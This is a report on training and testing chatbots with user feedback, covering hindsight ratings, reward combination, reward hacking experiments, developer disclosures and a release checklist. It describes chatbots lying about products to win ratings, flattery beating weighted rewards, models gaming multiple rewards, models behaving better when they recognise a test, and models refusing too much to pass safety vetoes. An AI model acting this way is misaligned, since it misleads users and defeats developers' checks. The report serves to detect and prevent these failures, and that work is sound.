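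Praise was a particular problem. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and thanked it when it did. A developer who rewards every praised answer will therefore reward some that break those rules.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to imitate answers that GPT-4o-mini had written either from scratch or after seeing the user's complaint. With the WildChat data, using answers informed by complaints raised one model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. But its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

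The two studies' findings differ less than their headline results suggest. Jin's large gains are mostly over an untrained model, and users' feedback added little on standard tests in either study. Jin's clearest benefit was on a test that partly measured how well answers suited a particular person, and that person's complaints should help most with this.

Filtering probably explains much of the remaining difference. Jin's method gained 23.4 points on the test with WildChat users when a reward model removed poor examples, but only 2.5 without this filtering. Liu and colleagues did not filter the rewritten answers they trained on. They also used imitation, which did worse than training on pairs in Jin's experiments.

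The judges may also be at fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback helps a model fix a specific problem. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models then revised each answer with and without the feedback.

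| | Faults fixed without feedback | Faults fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. On real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Researchers who relied on such a judge could conclude that feedback was useless even when it had worked. Liu's results fit this explanation. Their reward model preferred the answer written with feedback 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when also given the complaint.

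The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. An AI model checked whether each fault had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed well with human ones on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be the checker's. The study tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on them.

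Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that applied only to the person making them, about half the total. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the model should remember that for this person but can still give others recipes with cheese. Developers need this filter before they train a shared model on replies. They also need to check factual corrections, because a user who insists on a wrong date sounds much like one who is right, and a model trained on unchecked corrections can learn to give in.

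### Ratings made with hindsight

A reply can reveal only what the user has noticed so far. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot falsely claims that one of the shop's models has it. The customer buys the television, thanks the chatbot and rates it five stars. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the customer gives the rating after finding out that the claim was false.

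Their chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each outcome using a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $800 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $600 scored 0.75.

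During training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and chose between pairs of conversations. It judged them straight after the purchase in one version, and only after learning whether the product met the requirement in the other. As training on immediate judgements continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Training on the hindsight judgements raised both.

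Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

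A developer who collected star ratings at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, even though one of them left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

The experiment was simpler than real shopping. The researchers chose the requirements, wrote the chatbot's replies in advance and revealed the outcome within the same session. People who bought nothing got no new information, so their second rating could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned a similar behaviour, which a second rating of this kind would not detect.

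Developers don't have to wait for real outcomes, because an AI model can simulate them. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the reward for overselling, even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the simulator never sees the chatbot's claims. For example, a chatbot's praise for a television would not improve the simulated result of buying it. But an inaccurate simulator can still favour the wrong product. In shopping, the simulator can check a table of product features. It has no such table for predicting how a user's brother will react to a letter, so it can only produce a plausible story, which developers should not treat as an outcome.

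### Surveys after the event

When existing data doesn't record the outcome, the developer can ask the user later. The delay should match the task. A day is enough for a recipe, but someone disputing a bill may need a month. It is also better to ask about events than satisfaction, because politeness is less likely to affect the answer to "Did the company refund you?" than to "Were you happy with the advice?"

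The developer should select people for the survey at the time of the conversation. If the survey appears only when people next open the app, it will miss those who gave up on the product and those who solved their problem and had no reason to return. The invitation should not mention the subject of the conversation, because a notification asking how a pregnancy test went could do serious harm on a shared phone.

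Many people won't reply. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether the advice worked, 200 answer, and 160 say it did. The success rate among those who answered is 80%. Among everyone asked, it could be anywhere from 16%, if the advice worked for none of the other 800, to 96%, if it worked for all of them.

A second, smaller survey can narrow this range. The developer picks 50 of the 800 at random and offers to pay them for a short call. If nearly all agree and half report success, the estimate for the whole group is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%, or 56%, far below the 80% from the first survey alone.

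Surveys on this scale supply too few answers to train a model directly, but developers can use them to check whether a signal that is easier to collect is reliable. If users who wrote "thanks" report no better results two weeks later than users who complained, the developer has a good reason not to use thanks as a training signal.

### Outcomes the product can observe

Some products record the outcome themselves. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained an assistant on purchase records from the online retailer JD.com. The assistant writes a ranked list of recommendations, and its reward depends on where the product that the customer bought appears among the top ten:

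reward = 1 / log₂(position + 1)

A list scores 1 if it ranks the purchased product first, 0.5 if third, and 0 if the product is missing. This avoids guessing whether the customer was being polite. But purchases are rare and come late, so it is unclear which of ten earlier answers persuaded the customer. A second stage therefore learns from the customer's next messages. An AI model sorts these into types, such as criticism or a comparison between products, and discards messages that only change the subject.

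A purchase doesn't show that the customer benefited, since they may have bought the wrong television. Returns would be a better measure, although some people keep a disappointing product because sending it back is a nuisance. Outcomes also have causes other than the chatbot. A student who used one may pass an exam because she had a good teacher. The developer needs an A/B test to find out what the chatbot contributed.

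### When the signals disagree

In an invented example, a man who has lost his job asks for an angry email demanding the severance pay he thinks his employer owes him. In answer A, the assistant writes the email at once. In answer B, the assistant asks what his contract promises, then writes a firm request that quotes the relevant clause.

| Signal | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer by this signal |
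|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | 5 minutes | 18 minutes | B |
| Tone of his next message | "Perfect, thanks" (+1) | "Redo it, I only wanted an email" (−1) | A |
| Survey after two weeks | 2 out of 5, because the employer never replied | 4 out of 5, because the employer paid | B |

B, the better answer, scores higher on session length here, but only because the man had to find his contract. A chatbot that encouraged him to complain about his manager for an hour would have scored even higher. If the developer instead treated short sessions as a sign of efficiency, A would score higher than B.

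The tone of his message shows that B annoyed him, which is useful to know. B could have explained why it was asking about the contract. But he wrote the message before sending anything, so it contains no information about which email would work.

The survey comes closest to measuring what the user wanted, but it can still mislead. He saw only one of the two answers, so he cannot know what the other would have achieved, and the employer may have been about to pay anyway. The survey also misses anything he did not notice, such as a second payment that was due under the contract but not mentioned in either email. Randomly assigning several hundred similar users to A or B would make chance matter much less, but someone who knew employment law would still have to look for the missed payment.

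### Permission to use signals nobody gave

Users give a thumbs-up deliberately, but someone who asks for a different answer or closes the app probably doesn't know that this may become a training label. The stored conversation is just as private in either case, so a setting that turns off training should also cover replies, retries, edits and session times. Otherwise a developer could still infer ratings from the behaviour of users who refused to give them.

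The studies of chat logs got their data in very different ways. WildChat gave users free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Irvine and colleagues publicly released their anonymised training data, about 50 million partial conversations from an app where people talked to artificial friends.

Some of the more useful signals are also more intrusive. Jin's method builds a profile of each person's preferences from their past conversations, and tracking an outcome can mean linking a chat to a purchase, an exam result or a medical record. The developer should ask separately for permission to link these records and explain which ones it will use. A survey invitation is a convenient place to ask, because the user can see what the developer wants to know and can ignore the invitation.

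## Combining sources and testing the result before release

A developer with the right permissions may have thumbs-up clicks, raters' verdicts, a grader's scores and survey answers for the same product, and these sources will often conflict. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each model response, so the developer has to decide how much each source counts and whether any source can override the rest. The developer then has to test whether the trained model is fit to release.

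### Adding the scores together

The usual method is a weighted sum. Suppose the primary signal comes from trained raters and an AI grader, the user signal predicts thumbs-up, and both run from 0 to 1. A sound answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0 with users. A flattering one scores 0.4 and 1.0. If w is the weight on the user signal, the totals are:

- sound answer: 1 − w
- flattering answer: 0.4(1 − w) + w, or 0.4 + 0.6w

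When w is 20%, the sound answer scores 0.80 and the flattering answer scores 0.52. The two tie at 37.5%, and at 50% the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.50.

In general, the flattering answer wins once w, the weight on user ratings, exceeds p / (p + u), where p is the sound answer's lead on the primary signal and u is the flattering answer's lead with users. Here that limit is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%. If the flattery is subtler and scores 0.9 on the primary signal, p shrinks to 0.1 and the limit falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. A weight low enough to keep crude praise from winning can therefore be far too high when the flattery sounds calm and reasonable.

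Weights are also misleading unless the signals use the same scale. If users give one to five stars and the primary signal runs from 0 to 1, weights of 10% for the stars and 90% for the primary signal let the stars move the total by up to 0.4 and the primary signal by up to 0.9. The stars then have about 31% of the influence.

### Letting one source overrule the others

With a veto, an answer gets no reward if its primary score is below a set minimum, however much users like it. If the minimum is 0.7, the flattering answer that scored 0.4 gets no reward, regardless of the weights.

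The veto does not eliminate flattery that the grader scores at 0.8. If user ratings had half the weight, the flattering answer would beat the sound one by 0.9 to 0.5. Combining the veto with a low weight for user ratings reduces the problem but does not remove it. At a weight of 10%, the same flattering answer loses by 0.82 to 0.90, but one that the grader scores at 0.9 still wins by 0.91 to 0.90. The closer the grader's scores for the two answers are, the lower the weight of user ratings has to be.

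Both safeguards also depend on the primary scores being right. If the grader gives a manipulative answer the same perfect score as a good one, even a tiny weight on user feedback is enough for the manipulative one to win. The filters in the booking simulation failed this way, by passing answers that quietly talked customers out of booking.

A refusal nearly always passes a safety veto, so a model can learn to refuse too much unless helpfulness is also scored. If every answer to a difficult message fails the veto, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that message. Somebody then has to write a good answer for the model to imitate.

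### Giving each source a different job

The developer can also keep user ratings out of the reward, so that the model gets no credit in training for pleasing the user who gave the rating. The developer can instead use users' complaints to find possible problems, have a reviewer decide what went wrong, and have raters, clinicians and graders define the better answer.

Reviewers who rely on complaints will find only the faults that users dislike. A user who is told that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, for example, is unlikely to complain. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample of conversations and a sample of those that users rated highly.

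For personal advice and emotional conversation, this division of work is the safest choice. Giving user feedback a small weight, subject to a veto, is reasonable for matters such as layout or tone in ordinary tasks, where users are the best judges and flattery has little effect on the answer.

### Experiments with several rewards

Recent experiments suggest that small weights protect less than the arithmetic implies. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). Short correct answers existed, so the models could have earned both rewards. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

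| How the researchers combined the rewards | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only for answers both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

In the three rows that average nine tokens, the model had stopped working through problems and was guessing. The rule in the last row scores a wrong answer 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Requiring answers to be both correct and short failed because long correct answers earned nothing, which gave the model little incentive to keep reasoning.

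The 10% weight failed partly because of how GRPO, the training algorithm, compares answers. It measures how far each answer's reward is from the group's average and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and two are short. The short ones each get 0.1 with a 10% weight or 0.5 with a 50% weight, and the rest get 0. After the division, each short answer scores about 1.7 above average in both cases, so reducing the weight has no effect here.

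Whether a weight is safe also depends on the model. In a second test, Li and colleagues rewarded models for giving a negative number as the final answer, which was rarely correct. With this reward weighted at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems, but a smaller one answered almost everything with a negative number and solved 4%.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Developers should therefore plot each signal separately during training, because a rising total can hide a fall in one of them.

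Their remedy gives more weight to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjustable ones. Format compliance was 70.2% with adjustable weights, compared with 94.4% with fixed ones. The same rule could be dangerous in a chatbot, because if honest answers kept user approval low, the rule would treat approval as a lagging reward and give it more weight.

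Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three options: take the average, take the lowest score, or reduce the score when the models are uncertain. Suppose three reward models give a flattering answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a sound one 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The flattering answer wins on the average, by 0.60 to 0.55, but loses on the lowest score, by 0.1 to 0.5. This works only if at least one model gives the flattering answer a low score. Reward models that learned from the same raters tend to make the same mistakes, and Li and colleagues note that such groups reduce gaming without eliminating it.

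Most of these results come from maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A chatbot's primary signal usually comes from another reward model or a grader, which the chatbot can learn to exploit, so protecting that signal may bring smaller gains. A diagnostic from Li and colleagues would transfer easily to chatbots. Before combining rewards, they trained a separate copy of the model on each one for 300 steps and measured how far it moved from the original. The copies trained on the side rewards moved at least 2.8 times as far as those trained on correctness. A chatbot developer could train a copy on user ratings alone, in a test environment, and read its output.

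### What developers disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can learn little about these choices from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only a few short paragraphs, which mention diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. It does not state whether thumbs-up data was used as a reward signal, who the raters were, or how OpenAI weighted the signals.

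Anthropic is somewhat more specific, though it doesn't give proportions. In a post on users' well-being, it says it bases its rewards for sensitive conversations on preferences collected from people and on data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". Google had introduced its list with "for example", so it was unclear whether the list was complete.

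Developers disclose more about their tests. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. These tests, like OpenAI's 2025 tests, use unusually hard cases. OpenAI also trained the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships.

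The card's main safety measure for difficult conversations is the share of answers that OpenAI's policies allow. Mild flattery usually breaks no safety policy, so a model could score well on this measure and still tell users what they want to hear. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, argues that pass-or-fail scores hide such differences. His audit of 8,830 answers from eight Gemini variants used five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific refusals were. Such scales let a developer see a model becoming slightly more flattering with each update.

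OpenAI has since broadened its mental health tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes this test, mental health conversations with adversarial simulated users, and performance in cases that users had flagged.

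Anthropic's cards also cover user well-being. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. It had largely addressed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and was working on a fix in training. This disclosure is useful to other companies because apps they build on either model don't automatically get claude.ai's prompt, so they have to test the model with their own.

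Outside tests have produced more mixed results than the developers' own. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a study of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

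According to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026), the advocacy group Common Sense Media found in October that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's better scores for under-18s, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be good enough.

### A release checklist

A test protects users only if a bad result can stop the release. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The developer should therefore set a limit for each item below before seeing any results.

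| Check | How to run it | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | Continue for 100 turns or more, and score late answers separately from early ones | Safeguards that weaken over time |
| Paired prompts | Send the same request twice, changing only a cue that the user is vulnerable | Bad answers aimed at a few susceptible people |
| Results by user group | Report failures separately for isolated users, young adults, each language and so on | Harm hidden by a good average |
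| Highly rated training samples | Have people read the answers that training rewarded most | Gaming the feedback, before it spreads |
| Testers' objections | Let people who have used the model delay the launch | Problems that no test was designed to measure |
| Monitoring and rollback | Release in stages, watch for agreed warning signs, and keep the old model ready | Failures that appear only with real users |

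The two messages in a pair might be identical except that one user lives with a sister and the other has seen nobody since a divorce. The answers may reasonably differ, so graders should look for failures rather than differences. Suppose a developer tests 400 pairs. In 30 of them, only the answer to the isolated user fails, and in 10, only the other answer fails. If isolation made no difference, these 40 cases would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in roughly one in 450 such tests. Some pairs should differ only in a detail that seems irrelevant, such as the user's favourite colour.

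To compare failure rates across groups of users, developers need enough conversations from each group. Suppose answers fail 1.5% of the time for most users and 11.5% of the time for the 5% who are isolated. The average is 2%, which looks acceptable. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 50 from isolated users, and even if none of those failed, the true failure rate for that group could be as high as 6%. If none failed in 300 conversations with isolated users, the upper limit would be about 1%. Developers can run these tests with simulated users and with volunteers who have filled in a loneliness questionnaire, so they don't have to guess which customers are lonely.

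Reading samples takes little work and finds common faults quickly. If 2% of the most highly rated answers are manipulative, a person who reads 200 has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If only one in 1,000 is manipulative, the chance falls to 18%, so reviewers should concentrate on personal conversations.

Testers will sometimes object to a harmless change because they liked the old version. Under a fair rule, a single objection would delay the launch for a week while someone designs a test for it, and only a person with no responsibility for growth targets could overrule the objection, in writing. Requiring proof at the outset would exclude objections like those of OpenAI's testers in 2025, who could only report that the model felt slightly off.

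None of these checks replaces a comparison with people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a trained system with adversarial prompts and with human judgements not used in training. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its alignment tests can establish. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later OpenAI card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

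Developers need to keep measuring a model's answers after release, using conversations they have permission to examine. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its rules on emotional reliance had become about 80% less common in real traffic.

### A companion app with 100,000 users

Suppose a small company runs an app in which 100,000 adults a week talk to a fictional friend. The app uses another developer's model, and the company wants to train a warmer version. Each user receives about 30 replies a week, for a total of 3 million. If users rate 0.6% of replies and one user in ten has agreed to let their data be used for training, the company gets about 1,800 usable ratings a week. Collecting 100,000 ratings would take more than a year.

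That is too slow for a good reward model, and on this app most ratings would concern personal conversations anyway. The company therefore gives each source a separate job:

| Source | Job |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | Write the rules and model answers for crises, delusions and dependence |
| Paid raters | Judge whether ordinary replies are warm, interesting and in character |
| AI grader | Score every training answer, with a veto on encouraging users to rely on the app instead of people |
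| Simulated users | Supply long conversations and paired prompts for testing |
| User ratings | Point reviewers to faults, with no weight in the reward |
| Time spent and return visits | Warn of heavy use, never serve as a reward |

If a third of the ratings are thumbs-down, reviewers have 600 conversations a week to examine. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours, so the company needs slightly more than one full-time reviewer. It can afford this review more easily than the data for a reward model.

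The company excludes several kinds of data from training:

- everything from users who have not agreed, including their edits, retries and session times;
- conversations with anyone who appears to be under 18, whom it also removes from the app;
- approval from users whom a broadly set crisis detector has flagged, about 10,000 people a week;
- conversations that are mainly about another person's health, sex life or alleged crimes.

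At the rates OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 150 of the app's users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and a companion app may well attract more. A live test on 2% of users would include only about three of them, too few to show whether the new version is safe in a crisis, so the company has to rely on simulated patients and clinicians' reviews before release. This testing includes role-play and stories about suicide, because Transluce found weaknesses there and this app's users spend much of their time on role-play and stories.

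Before training starts, the company writes down what will stop the release:

- a single confirmed answer that helps someone plan suicide or tells them to stop prescribed medication;
- more failures for the vulnerable user than for the other in the paired prompts, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain;
- a higher failure rate after turn 80 than in the first 20 turns;
- more encouragement of dependence than in the current version, according to clinicians who do not know which version they are reading;
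- greater loneliness or dependence than in a comparison group, in a supervised four-week study of volunteers;
- an unresolved objection from a tester, or a rehearsed rollback that takes more than an hour.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement. A company with fewer isolated users might accept a slower rollback, but a looser rule on suicide would be hard to justify.

Suppose the new version passes every test except the paired prompts, where the split is 30 to 10. The company stops the release, even though volunteers prefer the new version to the old one and the average failure rate has fallen. Reviewers read the highest-scoring training answers and find that the grader has been crediting lines such as "You can always come to me first" as reassurance. They add an item that penalises such lines, train again and write 400 new pairs, because they have already used the old ones to guide the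 correction.

This time the split is 14 to 11. Chance could easily explain that, but with 400 pairs the failure rate for the vulnerable user could still be about three percentage points higher. The company therefore releases the version to 2,000 volunteers first and runs more pairs while they use it. It returns everyone to the old model if the difference reappears or if the number of people who talk to the app for more than three hours a day starts to rise.
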